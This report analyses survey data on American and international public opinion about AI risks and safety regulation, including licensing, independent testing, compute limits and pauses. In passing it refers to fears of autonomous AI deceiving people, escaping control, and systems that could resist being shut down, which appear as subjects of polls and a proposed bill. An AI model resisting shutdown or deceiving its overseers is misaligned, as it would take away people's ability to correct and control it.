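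When people explain their distrust of AI in their own words, they mostly give everyday reasons. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on more than 10,000 Americans, found that two-thirds didn't trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it isn't under enough control or regulation. The last reason comes closest in these surveys to an unprompted demand for rules. Some people see the lack of regulation as one of the dangers, so their worry about AI and their support for regulating it are partly the same opinion.

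Quinnipiac's September poll asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, the distinction that matters most for safety measures. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and agents for 33%, while 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity. A third is a large share for a danger that few people have experienced, but the poll came soon after warnings about rogue agents, when agents were probably on people's minds. Because respondents had to choose, the poll doesn't show how many fear both.

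In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Members of both parties gave similar answers. Because people rated each aim separately, the poll doesn't show which they would put first if the two conflicted.

People who are more familiar with AI seem to worry less about some risks and more about others. In the Anthropic survey, 54% of people who used AI daily at work worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it at all. But in 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of the people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared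 with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. These surveys don't show that using AI changes people's minds, since younger people use it more and, in 2023, were also twice as likely as people over 65 to worry about AI ending humanity. But they are evidence against the idea that people fear AI mostly because it is unfamiliar.

### The five-country survey

In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of five countries, the most common concern was AI replacing human relationships (60%), while 57% were concerned about it causing mass unemployment (*On the Razor's Edge*, 2025). The three-point gap is too small to conclude much from, particularly as "mass unemployment" is a more extreme outcome than the loss of some jobs. The fears also differ by stage of life. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 52% of parents would worry if their child made friends with an AI, and 69% if the child formed a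 romantic relationship with one. Among students, 60% feared they would struggle to find work.

Seismic reports in its press release that women were 2.2 times as concerned as men, but it doesn't define the multiple, so the size of the gap is unclear. If the multiple applied to the 57% concerned about unemployment, about 78% of women and 36% of men would be concerned, a far wider gap than in American polls. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI, and 87% of women and 73% of men were at least somewhat concerned.

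Income mattered in Seismic's survey too, but in Quinnipiac's poll it made little difference to concern except in the highest-income households. The share very concerned was 40% in households earning under $50,000, 39% in those earning $50,000 to $200,000, and 31% in those earning more. Hope varied more with income than concern did. In YouGov's spring survey, 44% of people in households earning at least $100,000 expected AI to affect society positively, against 24% of those in households earning less than $50,000. These gaps fit Trippenbach and colleagues' idea that AI looks better to people for whom the system already works. But demographic traits accounted for only 8% of the variation in concern in Clearer Thinking's study.

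When Seismic asked people where AI would have its most positive effect over the next five years, the top answer was biosecurity and pandemic prevention, the field in which many experts fear that AI will help someone create a dangerous virus. *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a forum post about the result, interprets this as a sign that warnings about engineered pandemics haven't reached the public. A reader replied that the category combines two different things, and that most people were probably thinking of help with the next Covid-19. The reply is persuasive, but if people associate AI and viruses mainly with vaccines, few will demand tests of whether a model can help design a pathogen.

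### Which worries a safety measure would answer

People hold several of these worries at once, so no poll can divide public anxiety into shares that add up to 100%. The figures below come from different questions and show only roughly how common each worry is.

| Worry | How common it is | What a safety measure would do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 33% fear autonomous agents more than human misuse; 18% are very concerned about extinction | Evaluations can look for deception and dangerous autonomy; licensing, a compute ceiling or a pause can stop a system that fails or that nobody can test |
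| Misuse | 52% fear it more than autonomous agents; 63% are very concerned about deepfakes and 44% about weapons | Evaluations can detect help with weapons or cyberattacks, but do little about deepfakes |
| Jobs | 71% expect fewer of them; 45% are very concerned about AI replacing workers | Only a compute ceiling or a pause would help, by delaying more capable systems |
| Children and relationships | 60% in five countries are concerned about relationships | Evaluations would help if they covered how chatbots treat young or vulnerable users |
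| Corporate power | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies; 46% are very concerned about concentrated power | Independent evaluations and licensing take some decisions away from companies |

Safety measures best address the worry about losing control of AI, but this isn't most people's main worry. Across different survey questions, 18% are very concerned that AI will end the human race, 27% think extinction is likely, 33% fear autonomous agents more than misuse, and 38% are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Roughly a fifth to two-fifths of Americans seem to hold this fear strongly. That share is well below the 73% in the headline, but it amounts to tens of millions of people, enough to sustain a political movement.

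The 57% who are very concerned about declining human oversight may not all belong to that group, because "a decline of human oversight in decision-making" also describes an insurer whose software rejects a claim with no employee looking at it. Someone worried about that wants the right to a human decision, which none of the safety measures would provide. The eight in ten who want AI kept "under human control" may be just as mixed.

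The public and the designers of safety evaluations also mostly worry about different kinds of AI misuse. Evaluations concentrate on weapons and serious cyberattacks, while the public's greatest concern is deepfakes. Small, cheap programs can already produce a convincing fake voice, so a law that applied only to the largest models would not cover them. Labelling rules or criminal penalties would do more for someone who fears fake videos above all. The two sets of concerns partly overlap on scams and hacking, since testing whether a model can break into computer systems addresses some of what people fear about fraud.

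The grievance view is strongest on jobs. Worry about employment is growing faster than any other worry in these polls, and testing a model for dangerous behaviour would not help a worker replaced by a safe model. A pause would protect that worker for a time, so fear for jobs could create support for a pause, the most drastic safety measure, but not for testing. Worry about children's use of chatbots is easier to connect to safety rules. A testing requirement could include conversations with a simulated teenager in distress, although most proposals focus on tests for weapons, hacking and deception.

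Distrust of companies may do more than any single fear to make the public support safety measures, because the 45% of Americans who have no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies have a reason to want outside checks whatever harm they worry about. Distrust is a less reliable argument for licensing, because large companies can afford the lawyers and paperwork a licence requires and small competitors often can't. A voter who wants to weaken the biggest AI firms could reasonably support outside testing but oppose licensing that kept out their rivals.

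## Whether worried people are the one who support regulation

Academic researchers have surveyed people in the United States, in Germany and across a group of seven countries to test whether those who worry about AI are also the ones who want it regulated. The link was strong in the American survey and very weak in the other two, probably in large part because the American survey asked about slowing and banning AI, while the others asked whether AI should have rules at all.

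### Worry and support in an American survey

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses an online survey of 1,099 American adults, taken between May and July 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT appeared. The respondents came from commercial panels, and the researchers matched them to the census on age, gender, race, education, income and region.

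Respondents rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four statements measured worry: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent personally, people in the United States, or future generations. Respondents agreed least with the extinction statement, which averaged 3.86, just below the neutral point of 4, and most with the statement about future generations, which averaged 5.07. The researchers averaged the four ratings into one worry score, which had a mean of 4.56 and a standard deviation of 1.62.

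They built two policy scores the same way. The score for slowing AI combined support for public campaigns to slow development, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation (reverse-scored). The score for bans combined support for a ban on AI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres large enough to train such AI, and a global ban on developing sentience in machines. Respondents leaned only mildly in favour on average, scoring 4.79 for slowing and 4.71 for bans. These proposals divided people much more than a question about "more regulation" does.

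Bullock and colleagues then predicted each policy score from a growing set of traits and opinions.

| Predictors in the model | Variation explained in support for slowing AI | Variation explained in support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI | 8% | 6% |
| The same, plus trust in government, AI companies and AI technologies | 28% | 20% |
| The same, plus worry | 46% | 46% |

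With all predictors in the model, worry was by far the strongest. Its standardised coefficient was 0.49 for slowing AI and 0.59 for bans, while no other predictor exceeded 0.18 in either direction.

Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of support converts it to points on the seven-point scale, which gives about 0.76 for slowing AI (0.49 × 1.56) and 0.96 for bans (0.59 × 1.63). Among people with the same demographics, politics and levels of trust, the model predicts that someone who scores 1.62 points (one standard deviation) higher on worry will be 0.76 points more favourable to slowing AI and 0.96 points more favourable to bans. Someone who averages 6 on the worry statements should be about 1.8 points more favourable to bans than a similar person who averages 3, which is nearly the difference between a neutral rating and a 6.

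The table understates how well worry predicts support, because worry enters the model last and is counted only for the variation that the other predictors leave unexplained. Worry alone had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans, so it accounts for 36% and 41% of the variation by itself. The demographic, political and trust measures together add only about 10 points to the first figure and 5 to the second. Worry therefore also explains much of the variation that trust seems to explain, and the regression can't show which of the two is responsible.

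### Testing the American result

Respondents rated worry and policy on the same agree-disagree scale in the same interview, so a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content could have inflated the link between them. Bullock and colleagues ran a standard check for this kind of error, measuring how much of the variation in all the answers a single underlying factor could explain. The result was 37%, below the customary warning level of 50%, though they acknowledge that the check isn't conclusive.

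The opposing statements allow a better test of whether respondents tend to agree regardless of content. Respondents rated both "I support" and "I oppose" government regulation that slows down AI development. Someone who answers consistently will give two ratings that add up to 8. The averages, 4.90 and 3.40, add up to 8.30, so people leaned towards agreement by about 0.15 points per statement. This average lean is small, although some individuals may lean much further.

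Reversing the "oppose" rating also removes most of the effect of habitual agreement from the slowing score. The habit raises two of the three ratings and lowers the reversed one, so only a third of its effect remains in the average. The ban score has no reversed statement, so it keeps the full effect. If habitual agreement produced most of the link with worry, worry should predict support for bans far better than support for slowing AI. But the correlations are similar, at 0.64 for bans and 0.60 for slowing AI.

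Answers about trust in AI are a further sign that the link between worry and support for regulation is real. Respondents rated statements such as "I trust chatbots" on the same scale. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements, would make people who trust AI look more favourable to banning it, but trust and support for a ban had a correlation of −0.38. Acquiescence may inflate the link between worry and support a little, but it can't be the main source.

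It is less clear what respondents were worried about, because three of the four worry statements name no particular harm. The fourth, about extinction, makes up only a quarter of the score, and Bullock and colleagues didn't report its link with policy support separately. The result fits the demand view's prediction that, among people with the same politics, worried people want strict measures, but it doesn't rule out the grievance view, because some of these people may want to stop AI to protect their jobs.

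The survey also didn't ask respondents to rate measures like licensing or safety evaluations. It did cover a ban on large data centres, which is a severe compute limit, and a ban on AI smarter than humans, which resembles the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Someone who wants to stop the technology may consider licensing too weak, while a mildly worried person may prefer it to a ban. The strong link between worry and support for bans therefore doesn't show how closely worry is linked to support for milder measures.

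Respondents also may not have judged each ban on its merits. The ban score's internal consistency implies a typical correlation of about 0.56 between support for any two of the three bans, although they address different problems. Machine sentience is mainly a moral question about how to treat AI systems, whereas giant data centres matter to people who fear losing control of AI. Many respondents may have been expressing a general wish to stop AI, in which case the average of 4.64 on data centres doesn't reflect a considered opinion about computing power.

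Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test causes with these data and recommend experiments for the purpose.

### A weak link in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They measured worry by asking whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society, on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". They measured support by asking how much people agreed that AI requires regulation. Average agreement was 5.28 out of 7, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, with the United States at 5.40.

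The correlation between seeing AI as a risk and supporting regulation was only 0.11, so the first accounted for about 1% of the variation in the second. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and the most in favour of regulating it. But they rated every proposal in the survey highly, so part of their support may reflect a habit of giving high ratings.

The difference was larger in a regression that compared people within countries. People on the risk side of the scale scored 0.63 points higher on support than otherwise similar people on the opportunity side. But people at the neutral midpoint scored 0.21 points lower than those on the opportunity side, perhaps because they have no strong views about AI or its regulation. Support therefore doesn't rise steadily with worry, which helps to explain the low correlation.

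Other traits mattered about as much as worry. People with the most education scored 0.66 points higher than those with the least, people with high incomes 0.62 points higher than those with low incomes, and people over 65 0.60 points higher than those under 35. People who answered three factual questions about AI correctly scored 0.26 points higher than those who didn't. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, poorer people were more worried. If both results are right, the groups that worry most about AI are not the ones that most want regulation in general. All of Lundgren and Tallberg's predictors together, including country, explained only 15% of the variation.

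Several differences could explain why worry predicted so much in Bullock and colleagues' survey and so little here:

- An enthusiast can easily agree that AI "requires regulation" but is unlikely to want a ban, so a general question separates worried people from calm people much less well.
- The scale from opportunity to risk puts someone who expects both medical breakthroughs and disasters in the middle, next to people who expect neither.
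- Worry and support used different answer scales, so a habit of agreeing couldn't inflate the link. Support for regulation had a correlation of 0.23 with support for international cooperation, which respondents rated on the same agree-disagree scale. That is twice its correlation with risk, though people who like international agreements may simply like rules.
- About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, which told them to ignore the visible question and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Careless answers weaken every correlation.

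The difference in policies is probably the most important, since enthusiasts also accept general regulation in the German and American surveys below.

### When safety competes with innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

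A proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to win if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. Who wrote the rules and how widely they applied each made a difference of about 3 points. The preference for safety was 22 points in Britain, 21 in Germany, 17 in the United States, 14 in South Africa and 9 in Brazil. It was 3 points in India and 1 in China, both too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

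People who saw AI as more of a risk had a substantially stronger preference for safety than those who saw it as an opportunity. So did people who found its consequences unpredictable and those who expected it to affect them badly. Lundgren and Tallberg registered these predictions before running the analysis, and dropping respondents who failed the attention check barely changed the general pattern of preferences. This is the best evidence outside the United States that worried people want a different kind of regulation from calm people, though the two groups differ little on whether to regulate.

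However, worry mainly affected the aim people chose and had much less effect on their preference for government over company rules. This matters for licensing, which requires a public authority that can refuse a license. A worried respondent may want safety rules without being much more likely than an optimist to want the government to write them. People with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had the strongest preference for government rules. Their preference for government was about 9 points stronger than that of people with none of those advantages, but their preference for safety was about 9 points weaker.

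The experiment also presented safety only as a broad aim, not a specific rule. On a seven-point scale, respondents rated proposals aimed at safety only 0.22 points higher than those aimed at innovation, which still averaged above the midpoint. The experiment randomized the features of the proposals but not respondents' worry, so people who saw AI as a risk may have preferred safety for other reasons, such as a generally cautious temperament.

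### Fear and the strictness of rules in Germany

*Understanding support for AI regulation* uses telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany, which the polling firm forsa conducted for the federal government in June 2023. About 70% agreed strongly or somewhat that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, and 90% said there should be legal requirements for AI. Yet in the study's model, fear accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in support for legal requirements, compared with 13.4% for voting intention and 32.9% for views on whether the European Union's planned AI rules were strict enough. Fear was the dominant influence on those views, accounting for 87.7% of the variation.

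The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect answers that depend on each other. One arrow runs from fear of losing control to opinions of the EU rules, and another runs from those opinions to support for legal requirements. Among the most fearful, 48% thought the EU rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17% of the least fearful. Of those who considered the rules too weak, 93% wanted legal requirements for AI, as did 73% of those who considered them too strict. Combining the probabilities along both arrows gives about 91% support for legal requirements among the most fearful and 88% among the least fearful. The two groups therefore differ by 31 points on whether the EU rules should be stricter, but by only about 3 points on whether AI should have legal requirements.

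The percentages of variation make the links look stronger than they are. When 90% of all respondents say yes, a gap between 93% and 73% accounts for only 4% or 5% of the variation between individuals, not a third. The published figures seem to be shares of only the variation that the network can predict, which is much smaller, so they rank the predictors but don't show that any of them is strong. The researchers also decided in advance that attitudes couldn't influence demographics or politics, so the network's arrows aren't independent evidence of causation.

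The link between fear and wanting stricter rules may be less informative than it looks, because only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU regulation. Most people who judged its strictness therefore knew little or nothing about its contents, and their answers were probably another expression of how they felt about AI. A worried person who hears that the government is planning rules may well assume they won't be enough.

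### Support among people who aren't worried

Many people support safety measures without fearing for human survival. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards. Even if every concerned respondent supported the standards, the other 13 points of support would have to come from the 27% who weren't concerned, which means at least 48% of that group supported them. The real share is probably higher, since some concerned respondents presumably opposed the standards.

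The minimum is higher if worry is defined more strictly. Only 38% were "very concerned", so even if all of them supported the standards, at least 48 of the remaining 62 points, or 77% of everyone else, did too. These minimums don't show how much worry matters, because concerned people could still be far more supportive than everyone else, or somewhat less. Some of the 27% may worry about scams or jobs. But people clearly don't have to fear for human survival to support safety standards.

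Navigator Research found something similar in October 2026. Only 26% of frequent AI users were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 58% of people who used it rarely or never. Yet 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of the public as a whole. Overall, 40% of the public was more anxious than hopeful, which implies that frequent users made up about 56% of the sample and that about 71% of everyone else wanted more regulation. The two groups therefore differed by 32 points in anxiety but only about nine points in support for more regulation.

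People who rely on a chatbot every day have probably seen it make things up, so they may support regulation because they want it to work better, without wanting less of it. Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that better-informed people are more supportive of regulation fits this explanation. Alternatively, as the shallow-support view suggests, "more regulation" may be easy to favour when nobody has mentioned the drawbacks. Navigator asked only about the amount of regulation, so frequent users might oppose a rule that delayed the next version of a product they like.

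### Party and ideology

Party might identify supporters of regulation better than worry does. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July survey of 1,320 adults on a probability panel that allows a direct comparison of the two.

| Group | Expect AI's impact on the US to be negative | Say the government has done too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
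| Democrats | 41% | 80% |
| Independents | 46% | 61% |
| Republicans | 36% | 58% |
| Didn't use AI in the past month | 54% | 71% |
| Light users | 40% | 70% |
| Heavy users | 29% | 63% |

People who don't use AI were 25 points more pessimistic than heavy users but only 8 points more likely to say that the government had done too little. Democrats were only 5 points more pessimistic than Republicans but 22 points more likely to say that the government had done too little. The 8-point and 5-point gaps could both be due to chance. Independents were more pessimistic than Democrats or Republicans but answered the question about government much as Republicans did.

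Pew's survey *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found a similar split, with the parties equally concerned but differing on regulation. People who share a worry can still disagree about whether the government should act on it, because they already hold different views about government.

However, the partisan gap in worry depends heavily on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. YouGov found a gap half as large in July, when 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Navigator found nearly identical partisan gaps in anxiety (12 points) and support for regulation (13 points). Party may therefore influence worry as well as support, at least when people are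 asked to rate how serious the risks are.

Pollsters often describe support for regulation as bipartisan. The Annenberg Public Policy Center said of its February and March survey that demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue", because 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. The AI Policy Institute, which wants binding rules, calls partisan differences "negligible" in its own poll, where voters chose between mandatory safety standards and alternatives such as no regulation or a ban. Most people in each party do take the same side, but a senator whose voters split 58 to 42 has less reason to support a bill than one whose voters split 80 to 20.

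The Annenberg question may also exaggerate the divide over policy, because saying that the government has done "too little" criticises whoever is in office, which is easier for Democrats while a Republican is president. In 2023, under a Democratic president, Bullock and colleagues tested measures that mentioned no current policy. They found that political orientation made no significant difference to support for slowing AI, and that conservatives were slightly more favourable to bans (a standardised coefficient of 0.11, or 0.04 after controlling for worry and trust).

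Left-right ideology matters even less across countries. Lundgren and Tallberg measured it through views on income equality, public ownership and government responsibility, and found no significant link with support for regulating AI. People on the left were only slightly more likely than people on the right to prefer government rules. In Germany, 94% of left-wing voters and 88% of right-wing voters wanted legal requirements for AI. Disagreement between parties about AI seems to depend more on who governs and what they propose than on deep differences of principle, so it could grow quickly if one party championed a particular safety law.

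### Trust in government and in companies

Trust in government can go with more or less support for regulation, depending on which people one compares. In the American survey, people who trusted government more were less favourable to slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) and to bans (−0.20). Bullock and colleagues also built a broader measure by adding two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. This measure had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01), but in the full regression its coefficients were positive, at 0.16 for slowing AI and 0.12 for bans.

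The sign changes because people who score high on the broader measure of trust in government also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.50), and people who trust the companies are less favourable to slowing AI (−0.41). With only these two predictors, the standardised coefficient for trust in government is (−0.05 + 0.41 × 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50²), or about 0.21. Among people who trust the companies equally, those with more trust in government are more supportive of slowing AI, though this effect disappears in the public as a whole.

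Bullock and colleagues conclude that, among people with similar levels of worry and other kinds of trust, those who are confident in the public sector tend to support regulation. Raw correlations are more useful for identifying supporters, and they show that trust in government is a poor guide. The positive coefficient also fell to 0.08 for both policies when the researchers used only the question about trusting governments, so much of the effect may come from believing that governments are able to regulate AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and general support for regulation.

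Distrust of AI companies has a more straightforward link with support, but worry accounts for much of it. Adding worry to the American model changed the coefficient for trust in AI companies from −0.27 to −0.14 for slowing AI, and from −0.11 to 0.05 for bans, where it was no longer statistically significant. Distrustful people may want a ban because they expect the companies to release something dangerous, or people who already fear AI may come to distrust the firms that make it. Either way, distrust didn't help predict support for bans once the model included worry, which weakens the case that distrust drives support for safety measures more than fear does. Distrust may still matter more for independent testing, a direct check on companies that the survey didn't include.

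Low trust in government may have more effect on which form of regulation people accept than on whether they want regulation. In Pew's survey, 44% of Americans trusted the United States at least somewhat to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust in it. The AP-NORC poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found little confidence in either party to manage AI. Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. 48% picked independent experts outside government and industry, 33% picked a new federal agency and 21% picked AI companies, while 17% trusted none of the options. A worried person who distrusts both Washington and the companies can therefore more easily support testing by outside experts than a licence that only a federal agency can grant.

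## Support for licensing, evaluations, compute limits and bans

Since 2023, American pollsters have asked about nearly every kind of safety measure except limits on computing power. A majority usually approves, ranging from 55% to 86%, but support for the strictest option falls to 30% when people can choose a milder one.

### Independent standards and testing

Required safety standards are among the most popular rules for AI developers. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of adults supported making companies "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it and 5% gave no opinion.

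The question is less demanding than it looks, because slower development is a drawback only to people who want AI to move quickly. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. For those 77%, slower development is a benefit. At least 9 of the 86 percentage points of support must come from the 23% who chose neither slowing nor stopping, or about two-fifths of that group.

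Gallup found a similar result in 2025, when 80% of respondents wanted the government to prioritise AI safety even if development slowed, according to *Instead of Listening to Americans*, a page by the campaign group Demand Progress. The questions differ too much for the six-point gap to count as a trend.

Support for a related measure was lower in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, where 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release, 13% opposed it and 16% were unsure. The unsure share was three times that in Quinnipiac's poll, probably because online surveys record more undecided people than telephone polls do. Among respondents who took a side, the two results were close, with 85% backing testing in the institute's survey and 91% backing standards in Quinnipiac's.

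Support was lower, at 59% to 23%, when the institute asked about the federal government testing the most capable models for national security. Republicans supported this more than Democrats did, by 65% to 56%, which is unusual for a regulatory proposal. Some Democrats may have objected to the security framing, or to giving the job to an administration they distrust.

Neither pollster told respondents what would happen to a system that failed, such as whether the company would have to publish the result, fix the model or scrap it. People who all support "independent standards" may disagree about this. People also readily approve of a rule without being told what it would contain. In response to Quinnipiac's broadest question, 91% said it was important that the United States establish "guardrails" for AI.

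A University of Maryland survey, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told respondents about the drawbacks of regulation. They were receptive to the argument that it may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for domestic regulation that the researchers took from Congress.

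### A licensing or approval agency

Pollsters usually ask whether the government should treat AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats medicines, which companies can't sell without its approval. They rarely ask whether an AI company should need a licence. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked about a federal agency that would regulate the use of AI "similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices" (quoted by Stein-Perlman). Three months later, Elsey and Moss asked 2,444 adults nearly the same question for the think tank Rethink Priorities (*US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 2023). That August, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,001 registered voters about creating a federal AI agency (*Most Americans Want Federal AI Regulation*).

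| Proposal and pollster | Date | For | Against | Unsure | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA-like agency (Monmouth) | Jan 2023 | 55% | 41% | 4% | 57% |
| FDA-like agency (Elsey and Moss) | Apr 2023 | 70% | 21% | 9% | 77% |
| New federal AI agency (AI Policy Institute) | Aug 2023 | 56% | 14% | 30% | 80% |
| Formal review before release (AI Policy Institute) | June 2026 | 65% | 19% | 16% | 77% |

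Monmouth and Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question within three months of each other, but opposition in the Rethink Priorities poll was half that in the earlier Monmouth poll. Opinion may have moved a little in between, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, but differences in how the pollsters found and questioned people probably explain more of the gap. Support rose about ten points by 2026 when measured from the Monmouth poll, but fell slightly when measured from the Rethink Priorities poll.

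None of these pollsters has repeated its 2023 question word for word, so the trend can't be measured exactly. Support was probably already high in spring 2023 and has hardly changed among people with an opinion, while more people have formed one. In the AI Policy Institute's two polls, the share taking a side rose from 70% to 84%. Other recent figures are similar. In the institute's June survey, voters who had to choose between drug-style review and a light touch preferred review by 68% to 20%. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll published in early October wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

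The word "bipartisan" probably increased support for an AI agency. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. People who don't want the other party running an AI agency may accept one that neither party controls, though a president would appoint the head of a real agency.

The comparison with medicines also helps respondents, who know roughly what drug approval involves even if they have never thought about AI licensing. But "regulate the use of AI" and "a formal review process" are looser than licensing. A hospital regulator that checks diagnostic software would fit Monmouth's wording, and a review could end in advice that a company is free to ignore. These polls show that most people accept a government gatekeeper in principle, but they are weaker evidence that people want officials to be able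 to refuse permission.

Party matters less to support for these measures than to views on whether the government has done enough. In 2023, under a Democratic president, Elsey and Moss found Democrats more favourable to an FDA-like agency. In June 2026, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats supported formal review.

### Compute limits

The largest gap in the polling is on limits to computing power. The closest question is still the one Bullock and colleagues asked in 2023 about a global ban on giant data centres, the most severe kind of limit. The European Union already applies a milder kind, but there is very little evidence of what the public thinks of it.

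In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but this doesn't necessarily show support for compute limits. A government could provide an off switch by controlling access to specialised chips, by requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model from users, or by cutting the power to a data centre. Only the chip controls resemble a compute limit. The institute didn't specify a mechanism, so respondents may have had different ones in mind.

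The institute also asked about export controls on AI software and hardware, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported. Support for export controls isn't support for a compute limit, because someone who wants to keep chips from China may want American companies to have as many as possible. Opposition to a local data centre isn't either, because a neighbour who objects to the noise or the electricity bill may accept the same computers in another state.

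Compute limits are hard to poll on partly because a pollster would have to translate the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations into something familiar. A leading AI chip of 2023 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, ten thousand chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. "A system that takes ten thousand advanced chips a month to train" is easier to grasp, but respondents still wouldn't know whether that describes an ordinary chatbot or something far more powerful than any they have used.

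Researchers could test whether support for a compute limit depends on its size by asking half the sample about a limit of ten thousand chips for a month and the other half about a limit a hundred times higher. If support were the same in both halves, respondents would be approving of the idea of a limit, and the result wouldn't help a legislator decide where to set it. The experiment would be cheap, and it would also help test rules that take effect above a given amount of computing power. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* observes that expert perspectives on AI have made headlines while the public's views have received less attention. Compute limits are an extreme case, because experts have debated the exact thresholds but hardly anyone has asked the public about them.

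### A pause or a ban

Even a step as drastic as halting advanced AI development can draw majority support. In September 2026, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported on a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules, and permanently ban systems that surpass human cognition and can resist being shut down. In the poll, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans.

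The question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the 68% may include people who wanted only one of them. Some may also have approved because they liked the idea of a new regulator.

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked 1,000 registered voters a simpler question at the end of the same month. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. It also reports that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Opposition was ten points lower than support for the Sanders and Casar bill, even though the question didn't involve a law. One likely reason is that people more readily support a pause that ends once rules are in place, as the bill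 proposed, than oppose building superintelligence at all.

Conditions have the same effect elsewhere. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they show they can control it. The question encourages people to agree regardless of its content, and the word "until" lets them support the restriction without giving up the technology for good.

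The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, in which 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable or should never exist. For AI that only matches human experts, the figure was 57%, made up of 40% who wanted a halt until it is proven safe and 17% who wanted it never developed. Just 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible. The institute, which favours a prohibition, gave participants a short description of the key terms before asking.

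In that survey, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both, even though a pause would rule out slow development. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterward, or they may have supported any cautious option they were offered.

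Quinnipiac's question on pace separated these positions by offering four options and asking which came closest to respondents' views. Only 30% chose to stop until safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down, the most popular option. A CBS News poll published that month as *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. If Quinnipiac's and Data for Progress' respondents were similar, at least 38 of the 68 points of support for the Sanders and Casar bill came from people who preferred a pause to nothing but would have picked something milder from a longer list.

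Support for a pause was roughly the same in 2023 as in recent polls, although AI systems improved enormously in between. After the open letter of March 2023, YouGov tried three versions of a question on pausing some AI research and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% opposed. Elsey and Moss added a short account of the case against and found 51% in favour, 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. Among those who took a side, 67% favoured a pause in Elsey and Moss's survey and about 74% in YouGov's, compared with 73% for the bill in 2026.

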